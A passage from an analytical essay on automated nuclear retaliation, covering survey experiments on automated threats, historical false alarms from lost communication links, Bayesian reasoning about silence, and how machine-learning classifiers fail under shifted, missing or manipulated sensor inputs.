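The public results fit the premise better, but part of the effect may depend on the absence of an override. The first survey told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the second survey because a real system might well include an override. The difference in belief remained, but the difference in willingness to back down was small enough that chance could explain it. The change in wording may not be the only reason the results differed, since the two surveys used different people at different times.

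About two-thirds of the effect on the legislators came from the explicit nuclear threat itself. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing Putin's line, the human-controlled threat raised their opposition by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. A government could therefore have achieved most of the effect while leaving a person in charge.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side making them. In the first public survey, they led people to see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. Automation did not significantly increase any of these reactions.

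The experiments provide little evidence about retaliation after a country has lost its leaders. In the scenario, Russia was the aggressor, its leadership was intact, and it was threatening to use nuclear weapons first. The results show that automation can modestly strengthen such a threat when people accept that the system exists.

### Secret devices and bluffs

The device can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government would first have to convince its enemies that it had built one. The Soviet Union failed to do this with Perimeter, or never tried. American intelligence missed the significance of the 1984 test, and Blair's public account of the system appeared only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

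Announcing the device does not prove that it is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is very unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even an enemy with the code would not know whether the real equipment was running the same program. If automated threats bring an advantage, a state could also gain it without the danger by claiming to have automated its weapons while leaving people in charge. Rivals know this, so they have reason to discount every such claim, including true ones.

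Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why a claim to have such a system might still be believed. Recent progress in artificial intelligence makes the claim technically plausible. Leaders who publicly announce the system put their reputations at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm that it exists. A ruler who distrusts the army, or who is losing a war and ready to gamble, may seem more likely to have adopted one. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that an enemy may be worried enough to consider backing down if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that the claim is true.

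If a reasonable chance of automatic retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, a state can get much of the effect from an unconfirmed announcement and has little reason to build the system. Human-controlled retaliation would also already provide much of the deterrence, because an attacker cannot rule it out either.

### Time to wait

Another defence of automatic retaliation applies even if the enemy does not know about the system. Yarynich told the Wired journalist Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they received an unclear warning of an attack, they could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the warning turned out to be false. If the attack was real and killed them, retaliation would follow anyway, so they had less reason to launch before they were sure. This purpose would explain why the Soviet Union built the system without announcing it.

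The reasoning is sound for a device that waits for nuclear explosions, because such a device replaces an irreversible decision made on weak evidence with one that the leaders can usually reverse.

Yarynich's argument that Perimeter bought leaders time does not support Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which the system would respond to the warning itself. That would leave less time to discover that the warning was false. Nor does the argument show that the final step should be automatic, since the version of Perimeter he credited left that step to people. Leaders can wait because they are confident that retaliation will follow, and submarines with orders on board can provide the same confidence.

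Schwartz and Horowitz's preprint reviews a separate claim by some scholars that artificial intelligence might make early warning faster and more accurate, giving leaders longer to consider a response. This is an argument for better sensors, and it leaves the decision to launch with people.

### The cost of a wrong launch

The four premises do not account for the risk that the device launches by mistake. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but suppose the risk of a deliberate surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and an automatic device would halve it. The device would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as the war the device is supposed to prevent, the device makes the country safer only if it launches by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average.

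Submarines make this standard harder to meet. If they have already reduced the risk of a surprise attack to 1 in 10,000 a year, halving it again prevents one attack every 20,000 years, and the device has to be ten times more reliable to be worth having. Warning systems have failed far more often than either figure. In 1960, NORAD's system registered the rising moon as an attack, and on September 26, 1983, a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the report was a computer error and did not pass it on as an attack. An automatic device could require several kinds of evidence before it launched, but its designers could not show by testing that it would fail only once in thousands of years.

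Some wrong launches would occur without any malfunction. One of Schelling's conditions was that the adversary have control over its own actions. If terrorists set off the explosions, as in Barrett's scenario, the device retaliates against a country whose leaders did nothing. Schelling mentions a much milder automatic device, a slightly electric bumper that protected tanks from rioters. If the bumper goes off by mistake, someone gets a shock, so its owners can accept the risk of leaving it running without supervision.

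Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that an outsider could hack an automated launch system to start a war between two enemies, or to disable a country's retaliation before attacking it. They oppose building such systems, although their results suggest that a government might benefit from one.

Kahn reached the same conclusion in 1960. He argued that a failure of the Doomsday Machine would kill too many people, "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He thought that even a version under reliable human control would give a few individuals too much power. He expected most leaders to accept either concessions close to surrender or a large risk of surprise attack rather than buy the machine.

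Modern proposals are closer to a third device of Kahn's, the Homicide Pact Machine, under which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. Kahn considered its drawbacks similar but less extreme. He wrote that it was so dangerous because some people no longer found this way of thinking bizarre.

Kahn expected neither superpower to build a Doomsday Machine, largely because both had too much to lose. His reasoning does not cover weaker or more desperate governments. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation would be especially tempting for a state that fears losing its leaders to a first strike, and that a state doing badly in a conventional war might also adopt it. They propose a binding international ban on automated launch, which would go further than the informal understanding between Washington and Beijing. However, they expect compliance to be extremely difficult,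 if not impossible, to verify.

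## What a lost signal is evidence of

A launch system that treats loss of contact as a sign of attack relies on the inference that an enemy has probably destroyed whoever was at the other end of the line. That inference is weaker the more often lines go dead for other reasons. American command posts lost contact with radars in 1961, explosion sensors in 1965 and missiles in 2010, none of which had been attacked. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was a false detection rather than a loss of contact.

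### Four minutes in November 1961

In 1961 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had two radar stations, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), published in the Washington Star, describes the system's first serious communications failure. At 5 a.m. one day in late autumn, lights on a signal board at SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha showed that something was wrong with BMEWS. The officers knew that an enemy might well begin a war by destroying the radars. They alerted SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

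Both possible explanations seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but American intelligence had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to strike. A technical breakdown was supposed to be impossible, because several duplicate circuits would have had to fail at once. Before he knew which explanation was right, Power ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and prepare to take off. After slightly more than four minutes the lines came back, and SAC learned that the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed.

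*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's declassified Air Defense Command study, describes duplicate circuits that followed two routes from Thule. One ran through a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then along microwave relays through eastern Canada and the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, where commercial lines took over. Both routes ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the warning data on to SAC, so thousands of miles of separation in the north did not protect SAC against a fault in Colorado. According to Fryklund, the backup lines "all ran together at one point", and that was where the trouble occurred.

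The Air Force kept the exact cause secret. Three later accounts describe a single fault in Colorado but differ on what it was. Philips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, dates the alert to November 24 and attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to an AT&T switch, and the blog Disaster-Wise (2014) attributes it to a telephone technician.

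Philips and Fryklund also differ on what ruled out an attack. Philips writes that SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, and that its crew contacted the radar station and reported that nothing had happened. Fryklund mentions no such bomber and says the alarm ended when the lines came back. Both could be true, but Fryklund was writing only months afterwards. Philips also says that SAC lost contact with a third radar station, at Fylingdales in England, but Ray shows that Fylingdales did not start operating until September 1963.

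### Red lights in a blackout

The Bomb Alarm System was an American network for reporting nuclear explosions. According to Wikipedia's *Bomb Alarm System*, its optical sensors stood near cities and military sites and sent a signal by telephone or telegraph line after the flash and before the blast reached them. NORAD's official history of the previous half-year (NORAD, 1966) lists 99 areas with sensors and 12 places with displays.

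The displays showed green when a sensor was working normally, red when it had detected a nuclear flash, and yellow when it was out of order or out of contact. An officer who saw yellow knew only that information was missing. This is a better design than a single light that goes out, because no one has to guess whether a silent sensor has been bombed.

In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. Every sensor in the area should have shown yellow, but Philips reports that two, in different cities, showed red because of errors in their circuits. The display made nuclear explosions seem a plausible cause of the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

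Philips does not say what settled the matter. The display gave some grounds for doubt, since an attack large enough to black out the region should have turned more than two lights red. Officials had little else to compare it with. A second network for detecting explosions had reached only its first phase, which NORAD had described as a prototype covering the Washington area.

The evidence for this incident is thinner than for 1961. Philips says he follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where sources conflict, but this section has no contemporary report of the two red lights like Fryklund's for 1961. If the account is right, one power failure silenced most of the sensors and made two others report a nuclear explosion. That would make this the most relevant of the three cases to a trigger like Perimeter's, which looks for explosions and a loss of contact together.

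### Fifty missiles out of contact

The outage at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming on October 23, 2010 was the reverse case, in which a launch control centre could no longer monitor its own missiles. The control centres transmit in assigned time slots. Three days after the outage, while the Air Force was still investigating, a spokesman quoted by Cronk said that one centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" and that the crews received information they could not verify.

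Nobody seems to have inferred a nuclear attack. The officers treated the silence as a possible breach of security and checked whether anyone had tampered with the missiles. Security teams surveyed all 50 launch sites with television cameras and then inspected them in person, which took several hours. They found no sign of malicious interference. There had been no power failure, and the Air Force said backup systems were working throughout.

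The outage was an ordinary fault, but it lasted longer than the 30-minute flight of the missiles a crew might have feared, which matters for any system that counts minutes of silence.

### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once the line has gone dead:

**P(attack | silence) = P(silence | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(silence)**

The vertical bar means "given", and P(silence) is the probability of silence from any cause, including attack. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the probability of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, or about 1 in 1,100 a year. Suppose also that an ordinary fault silences the link in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months, and that an attack silences it 90 percent of the time.

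Over a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, 90 of which would silence the link. Ordinary faults would silence it 100,000 times. Of the 100,090 silences, 90 would come from attacks, so the chance that a silence means an attack is about 0.1 percent.

Silence is nevertheless strong evidence. It is 9,000 times more likely in an hour with an attack than in an hour without one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,000. The resulting odds are small because the odds were so low to begin with.

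An explosion sensor with the same error rates would report 90 percent of real attacks and give a false report in 1 hour out of 10,000, independently of the link. Silence and an explosion report would then coincide in 81 of the 100 attacks, but in only 10 of the hours without an attack. When both occur, the probability of an attack rises to about 89 percent.

Finally, suppose that in one hour in a million, or about once every 114 years, some event other than a nuclear attack both cuts the link and trips the sensor. Such events add 1,000 false coincidences to the 10 that arise by chance.

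| What the command post observes | Attacks that produce it, out of 100 | Hours without an attack that produce it | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Silence and an explosion report, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Silence and an explosion report, with a common cause | 81 | 1,010 | 7.4% |

The common cause accounts for only about 1 percent of all silences, but including it lowers the probability of an attack from 89 percent to 7 percent. A machine that launched on these two signals would launch by mistake between twelve and thirteen times for every attack it answered. Without the common cause, about one in nine of its launches would still be a mistake.

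More sensors do not necessarily help. If the same event also trips a third sensor with the same error rates, the probability of an attack stays at about 7 percent. It falls slightly, because the extra sensor misses some real attacks. If the event cannot affect the third sensor, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. It is hard to know in advance whether instruments share a weakness, and in 1961 SAC mistakenly believed that its circuits could not fail together.

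Borning found the same weakness in a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who proposed that the United States prepare to launch some missiles on warning. Garwin estimated that even if the missiles received 1,000 random signals a minute, the risk of one matching the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called the estimate "most misleading", because it left out all other possible causes of a mistaken launch.

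### Events that cut links and trip sensors

The 1-in-a-million figure represents a group of real events. What a command post's sensors measure determines which of those events would fool it.

A large earthquake can break cables and cut power while it shakes a seismic sensor. It produces no nuclear flash and normally no radioactivity, so optical and radiation sensors could tell it from an explosion if their own power and circuits survived. In 1965 there was apparently no flash for the detectors to pick up, and the circuits connected to them caused the false reports.

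A *conventional strike* on a command site could destroy its communication lines, kill the people inside, and register on pressure and seismic sensors. Flash and radiation sensors would again help. But this case is harder than an earthquake because an attack has happened and the leaders may be dead. The system would be wrong only in inferring that the attack was nuclear, and if it needed radiation readings before launch, it would have to wait for them.

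A *cyber attack* need not have any physical effect. If sensor reports and ordinary messages travel over the same network, an intruder could block the messages and forge the reports. Peacetime error rates are a poor guide to this danger because they reflect chance faults, while an intruder can deliberately choose the exact combination of signals that the trigger requires.

The sun caused a widespread failure of this general kind on May 23, 1967. According to the Space.com article *How a 1967 Solar Storm Nearly Led to Nuclear War*, a powerful flare made all three BMEWS stations, in Alaska, Greenland and England, appear jammed. The stations were too far apart for a local fault to have affected them all. Air Force officials at first assumed that the Soviet Union was responsible, and commanders began to prepare aircraft. Space physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News that the Air Force's space weather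 officers were trying to convince the chain of command that the sun was the cause while SAC was still putting more aircraft on alert.

Even a channel set up to check the others can fail from the same cause. By 1968, Philips writes, NORAD had three ways of knowing whether Thule had been attacked: direct radio contact, a bomb alarm, and a B-52 that circled nearby and could relay messages. That bomber crashed near the base in January 1968. If one of its weapons had produced a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm could have shown red while the radio link and the bomber both went silent, as in a successful attack on the base. Wikipedia says that the Bomb Alarm System stopped operating in 1967, so the alarm may already have been out of service, but the bomber and the radio link would still have gone silent together.

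### What changes in a crisis

An officer who loses contact during a crisis has good reason to think an attack more likely than on an ordinary day. In Bayes' rule, the crisis raises the *prior*, P(attack). Borning expected officers to be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error when tension was high.

A crisis also makes innocent failures more common. Crews work longer hours, engineers rush equipment into service, and armed forces may jam or damage each other's communications. During the Cuban missile crisis, Philips reports, the United States put unfinished radar stations into operation, so the planned overlap between them was sometimes missing. On October 28, 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and in their confusion they reported that a missile would hit Florida. The overlapping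 radars that should have revealed the mistake were not working, and the office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was doing other work because of the crisis.

The next table continues the illustrative example. In the second row, a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely and changes nothing else. In the third row, the crisis also makes ordinary silences and common-cause events 100 times more frequent.

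| Conditions | Silence alone | Silence and an explosion report, allowing for a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.09% | 7.4% |
| Crisis, attack more likely | 8.3% | 89% |
| Crisis, attack and innocent failures both more likely | 0.09% | 7.4% |

When attack and innocent failures become more likely by the same factor, the two changes cancel out. A real crisis will not raise both by the same factor, and nobody could measure the factors while it was happening. The error to fear is adjusting for the danger of war while still using peacetime failure rates. An officer or computer program that did this would be 89 percent sure of an attack when the evidence supported 7 percent.

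Perimeter is particularly prone to this error if, as most accounts say, leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. Its designers could measure how often the links failed in peacetime, but they needed the failure rate for the weeks before a possible nuclear war.

Unrelated events also begin to look connected. On November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis, the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving toward the Mediterranean. Borning recounts that the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. An analyst who multiplied the small chances of four separate errors would have concluded that something serious was happening.

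### Waiting, and asking a person

Defenders of a loss-of-contact trigger can reply that no sensible design would act on a few seconds of silence. The system could give the link time to recover and leave the final judgement to a person. Both measures make inferences from a lost signal more reliable.

Waiting helps distinguish a fault from an attack because most faults end, while a destroyed headquarters stays silent. Suppose only 1 in 100 innocent failures lasts more than an hour, but every silence caused by an attack does. After an hour of silence, the probability of an attack given silence alone rises from 0.09 to 8.3 percent. If there is also an explosion report, and the calculation includes the common cause, the probability rises from 7.4 percent back to about 89 percent. The 1961 failure lasted about four minutes and the 2010 failure nearly 45, so an hour's wait would have outlasted both.

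The improvement is smaller if the common cause does lasting damage. An earthquake or a conventional strike can leave cables broken for days, and another hour of silence then adds almost no evidence.

A state that waits risks losing whatever the attack can destroy in the meantime. After 30 minutes, it may have lost its missiles in silos and the radio stations that would send orders to its remaining forces. Submarines at sea allow a long delay, such as the 24 hours that Blair proposed, but a state with a few vulnerable missiles has no such reserve.

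A person can look for evidence that the system's designers did not include. According to Podvig, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one of the centres recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. A machine that followed the order as written would have put every centre on alert.

The same freedom to disbelieve makes it more likely that a real attack will go unanswered. If a person correctly dismisses 90 percent of the false coincidences in the example but wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the real ones, the probability that an approved launch answers a real attack rises from 7.4 to 42 percent, but the number of attacks that are answered falls from 81 out of 100 to 73. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable and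 did not expect an attack without a long crisis first. Both beliefs would have helped an enemy that launched a surprise attack.

People also need time and an independent source of information. The B-52 near Thule, if Philips is right, was useful because its radio link did not pass through Colorado. An officer in a sealed bunker whose instruments all depend on the same damaged cables can only repeat what they show. Borning adds that very short deadlines and the stress of a crisis worsen judgement, so the human check is likely to be weakest during a crisis, when it is most needed.

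Commanders usually guard against a mistaken delay by taking steps they can reverse. Power sent his bombers to the runway in 1961 but did not order them to take off. Even if he had, they would have turned back unless ordered to continue, and Fryklund wrote that SAC and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. During the false alerts of June 1980, the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off but stayed on the ground, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

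The other side can see these precautions and may raise its own alert level in response, which would seem to confirm the original alarm. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980. When reporters asked whether another false alert could set off such a chain, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross replied, "I'm going to duck that question," according to Borning.

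## How machine-learning components fail when their inputs change

A learned model normally keeps giving answers when its inputs change. Whether those answers lean toward "attack" or "no attack" depends on details that engineers may have settled for other reasons. If the inputs drift away from the training data, the share of attacks in that data can affect which way the answers lean. If a sensor goes dead, the answer depends on the number the software substitutes for the missing reading. If someone deliberately alters the input, that person chooses which answer to push the model toward.

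The officers who lost contact with Thule in 1961 knew that they were missing information, but people who receive a classifier's answer may not learn that anything is wrong.

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from photographs, vehicles, batteries and exam questions. A limited search found no public test of a learned model on nuclear warning data, and governments would probably keep such a test secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military systems to have the same weaknesses as other AI systems. That is a reasonable assumption for weaknesses that result from how networks compute, but the percentages below would not apply to a missile-warning system.

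### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier that sorts images into "launch" and "no launch" computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters:

**confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))**

Here e is about 2.718. A gap of zero gives 50 percent confidence, a gap of 0.5 gives 62 percent, and a gap of 5 gives 99 percent. For images that resemble the training data, engineers can check whether answers with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. For images unlike the training data, the formula still produces a percentage, but nobody has checked how often answers with that percentage are right.

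Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost completely confident about nearly any input that is large enough. The proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. The argument has three steps:

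1. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The number of such patterns is finite.
2. Suppose an engineer multiplies every pixel of an image by 2, then by 3, and so on. At some point the pattern stops changing, and from then on each class's score follows a straight line.
3. Unless two classes have identical formulas, one line almost always rises faster than the others. The gap between the top score and the rest then grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100 percent.

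Suppose an unfamiliar image gives "launch" a lead of 0.5, which corresponds to 62 percent confidence. A faulty amplifier then makes every pixel ten times as bright. If the constant terms in the formula are negligible, the lead grows to 5 and the confidence to 99 percent, although the image contains no more evidence of a missile. If "no launch" had led by 0.5, the same fault would have produced 99 percent confidence in "no launch".

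The theorem therefore predicts overconfidence but not which class will win. That depends on the slopes that training happened to leave in a region with no data. An engineer can calculate the winning class for a particular input, but a different input may give the opposite result.

Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up the brightness of random-noise images before their trained networks were 99.9 percent confident. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers would not catch these cases. Adding an extra class to the network can prevent arbitrarily high confidence, according to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023).

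The theorem doesn't cover every modern design. Many current networks rescale signals internally, so their scores need not grow in proportion to the input.

### The drift toward a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to approach a constant, which was often close to the best prediction possible without using the input.

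They tested this on eight data sets of images and text, with several network designs and three ways of scoring errors during training. To measure how unfamiliar a new set of inputs was, they trained a simple model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. For example, when they added noise to photographs of cars, a network that sorted images into ten equally common classes moved toward giving each class a probability of 10 percent.

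Kang and colleagues explain this by the size of the signals inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each layer also adds constants that do not depend on the input, and these dominate the output once the signal is small. The researchers measured both effects and proved related results for a simplified class of networks.

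The two findings concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein's theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as a raw voltage or a count of radar returns. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to ordinary images, because pixel values have a maximum. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content, such as sketches in place of photographs, and their proofs assume that the inputs are bounded. Both effects can occur in the same network, with unfamiliar content shrinking the internal signal and a stronger input enlarging it again.

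Hein's measurements partly support Kang's finding. A network trained on photographs of everyday objects averaged 95 percent confidence on new photographs of the same kind, but 80 percent on images of house numbers and 83 percent on random noise. All four networks that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way were less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But 83 percent confidence on random noise is still far above the 10 percent of a constant guess.

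When Hein and colleagues brightened the noise and clipped it to the valid pixel range, these networks gave more than 95 percent confidence to nearly all of the images. The images looked like nothing in the training data, yet the predictions did not drift toward the constant. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs or how far it goes, so a designer cannot treat it as a default state.

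### Why the share of attacks in the training data matters

Where the drift does occur, it has a direction, which comes from the labels in the training data. Standard training penalises a classifier according to the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose a share q of the examples are attacks, and a network that ignores its input always gives an attack the probability p. The average penalty is

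**−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the best constant guess is the share of attacks in the training set. The table shows the penalty for four guesses.

| Constant guess for "attack" | Average penalty, 1% attacks | Average penalty, 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 3.454 |
| 1% | **0.056** | 2.308 |
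| 10% | 0.127 | 1.204 |
| 50% | 0.693 | **0.693** |

If attacks make up 1 percent of the training examples, the network's estimated probability of an attack moves toward 1 percent when it sees an unfamiliar image. Engineers often rebalance a training set like this, because a model that always answered "no attack" would be 99 percent accurate but would never detect an attack. If engineers repeat the attack examples until they make up half the set, the estimate for the same unfamiliar image moves toward 50 percent.

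Suppose the alarm sounds when a network's output exceeds 50 percent. The first network tends not to trigger it for unfamiliar images, which is correct for a new kind of forest fire but wrong for a new kind of missile. The second network's output drifts to the threshold, where small differences between images determine whether the alarm sounds. If the engineers lower the threshold to 30 percent to avoid missing a real attack, the second network tends to trigger the alarm for any unfamiliar image. Someone who rebalanced the training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images would also have changed which way the network tends to fail, perhaps without noticing.

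The 50 percent is also misleading as a probability. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks in effect starts from even odds, whereas the previous section's example of a calm hour had an attack probability of 1 in 10 million. Engineers can correct for the difference with Bayes' rule, but this requires the real frequency of attacks, which is unknown.

The 1 and 50 percent figures come from the mathematics of the penalty, not from an experiment with rare attacks. Real inputs may not drift far enough to produce them.

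Some unfamiliar inputs push the output away from the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the constant guess, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised the estimates. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the estimates rose because the noise happened to resemble a feature that the network used to judge age.

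A missile-warning network could have the same problem with any disturbance that resembled a rocket plume, much as NORAD's software misidentified the rising moon as an attack in 1960.

### What the software puts in place of a missing sensor

A model that takes eleven sensor readings needs eleven numbers every time it runs. If one sensor stops reporting, other software has to supply a substitute, usually zero, the average reading from the training data, or the last value received. The model then processes the substitute as it would a real measurement.

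A simple warning model, with invented numbers, takes two inputs, infrared brightness and radar return, each on a scale from 0 (nothing there) to 1 (a clear missile signature). It adds the two readings, multiplies the total by 6 and subtracts 6 to get the score gap in favour of "attack". When both sensors show a missile, the gap is 6 and the model puts the probability of an attack at 99.8 percent. When both show nothing, the probability is 0.2 percent. The next table shows the model's output after the radar has gone dead.

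| Substitute for the radar reading | Value | Attack probability if infrared shows nothing | Attack probability if infrared shows a bright spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Average of a balanced training set | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| Stale reading from a moment when the radar saw an object | 1 | 50% | 99.8% |

The bright spot may be a missile or a burning oil well, and without radar the model cannot tell them apart. Its output is 50, 95 or 99.8 percent depending on which value replaces the missing radar reading, and that value may be set in a single line of code written before anyone trained the model. In this example, zero pushes the output toward "no attack" because zero is also what a working radar gives when the sky is empty. The Bomb Alarm System avoided this confusion by using a separate yellow light for a sensor that was out of contact.

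The effect of substituting a zero also depends on whether it happens before or after the data is rescaled. Engineers usually rescale each channel so that its average is zero and its standard deviation, or typical variation, is one. A zero inserted after rescaling therefore represents an average reading, while one inserted before can represent an extreme reading. For example, if a temperature sensor averages 300 kelvin with a standard deviation of 10, a zero inserted before rescaling becomes a value 30 standard deviations below average, well outside the training data.

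*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how badly such faults affect models that estimate a quantity from other sensors because measuring it directly is difficult or expensive. One task is to estimate a car's tyre temperature from eleven channels of driving data, and another is to estimate heart rate from a wrist-worn device. The benchmark uses nine data sets and six types of model, and simulates ten kinds of fault in one sensor at a time.

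The most damaging fault overall was a sensor stuck at a fixed value, which raised the average error by 92 percent. The mildest, a sensor that partly compressed its extreme readings, raised it by 7 percent. On the simulated chemical plant task, most models stayed within 1 percent of their normal error, but on the battery-charge task, every model's error at least doubled, and one type of model had about nine times its normal error.

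Every model also did worse, in at least one setting, than a program that ignores the sensors and always answers with the average from the training data. This result tests Kang's finding, because the average is the best constant guess for this kind of task. If a faulty sensor had only moved the models toward that guess, they would have done no worse than the program. In those settings the fault must have pushed the answers somewhere else.

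Brandt and colleagues do not report whether the estimates were too high or too low. Their measure squares each error before averaging, so an estimate 10 degrees too high counts the same as one 10 degrees too low. This is standard and suits an accuracy benchmark, but a designer who needs to know the direction of failure would have to rerun the tests and keep the sign of each error.

Models based on decision trees held up better than most of the neural networks, without special training. A likely reason is that a tree only compares each reading with fixed thresholds, so a reading far beyond the last threshold has the same effect as one just past it. Special training made a neural network more robust, but every method Brandt and colleagues tried increased its error when the sensors were working.

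Error rose much less when the software knew which sensor had failed. Brandt and colleagues simulated a fault detector that replaced the failed sensor's reading with its average from the training data. With this replacement, a network trained with whole channels randomly blanked out had an average error only 3.4 percent above normal. This result depends on the detector noticing the fault, and some faults in the benchmark, such as a slow drift, can keep a reading within its normal range.

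A second sensor is not always a safeguard if one model combines the two. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), which examines systems that label a three-dimensional scene using a camera and a laser scanner, reports that adding a corrupted sensor can give a worse result than using a single sound one. It also reports that sensor failures and drifting calibration can cut the quality score of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points. A design that estimates how reliable each sensor is lost 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for the baseline system.

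A learned model that merged satellite and radar warnings into one answer could lose some of the protection that comes from having two sensors that rely on different physics, because an error in either stream would reach the combined output. People who see the two reports separately can notice when they disagree.

### A comparison without machine learning

Conventional code can fail in the same way, as the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, did. MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The original version read this angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

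On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor read far too high. MCAS treated the reading as the real angle and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The sensor was still sending numbers, so the software had no missing signal to detect. The second sensor's readings contradicted the first's, but MCAS did not compare them. Boeing's revised software compares them and keeps MCAS off when they differ by more than a few degrees.

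Anyone who read the specification for MCAS, which was conventional software, could work out before the first flight that a falsely high angle-of-attack reading would make it push the nose down and a falsely low one would leave it inactive. But a neural network that used the same sensor among dozens of other inputs might push the nose down for some combinations of readings and not for others, and engineers would have to test it to find out which.

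### Random noise and deliberate manipulation

Corrupted input is present but wrong, whether through interference, a damaged file or tampering. Random corruption and deliberate manipulation have such different effects that testing for one reveals little about the other. Hein and colleagues measured both on the four networks they had trained in the ordinary way. They generated images of random noise, then altered them to raise the network's confidence. The altered images still look like noise to a person.

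| Network trained on | Average confidence on its own kind of image | On random noise | On deliberately altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 75% | 61% | 100% |

Random noise lowered every network's confidence, while the deliberate alterations raised it to the maximum. Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Deliberately altered digits were less like the training data than ordinary digits were, but the network's predictions for them moved further from the constant guess. The alterations seemed to strengthen the network's internal signals, whereas random changes usually weaken them.

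Engineers can estimate the effect of random noise by testing a network on many noisy images, and they may find that its output usually drifts toward "no attack". That estimate doesn't protect against an attacker, who deliberately looks for exceptions. A million images with random noise could all produce "no attack" even if an altered image that produces "attack" exists.

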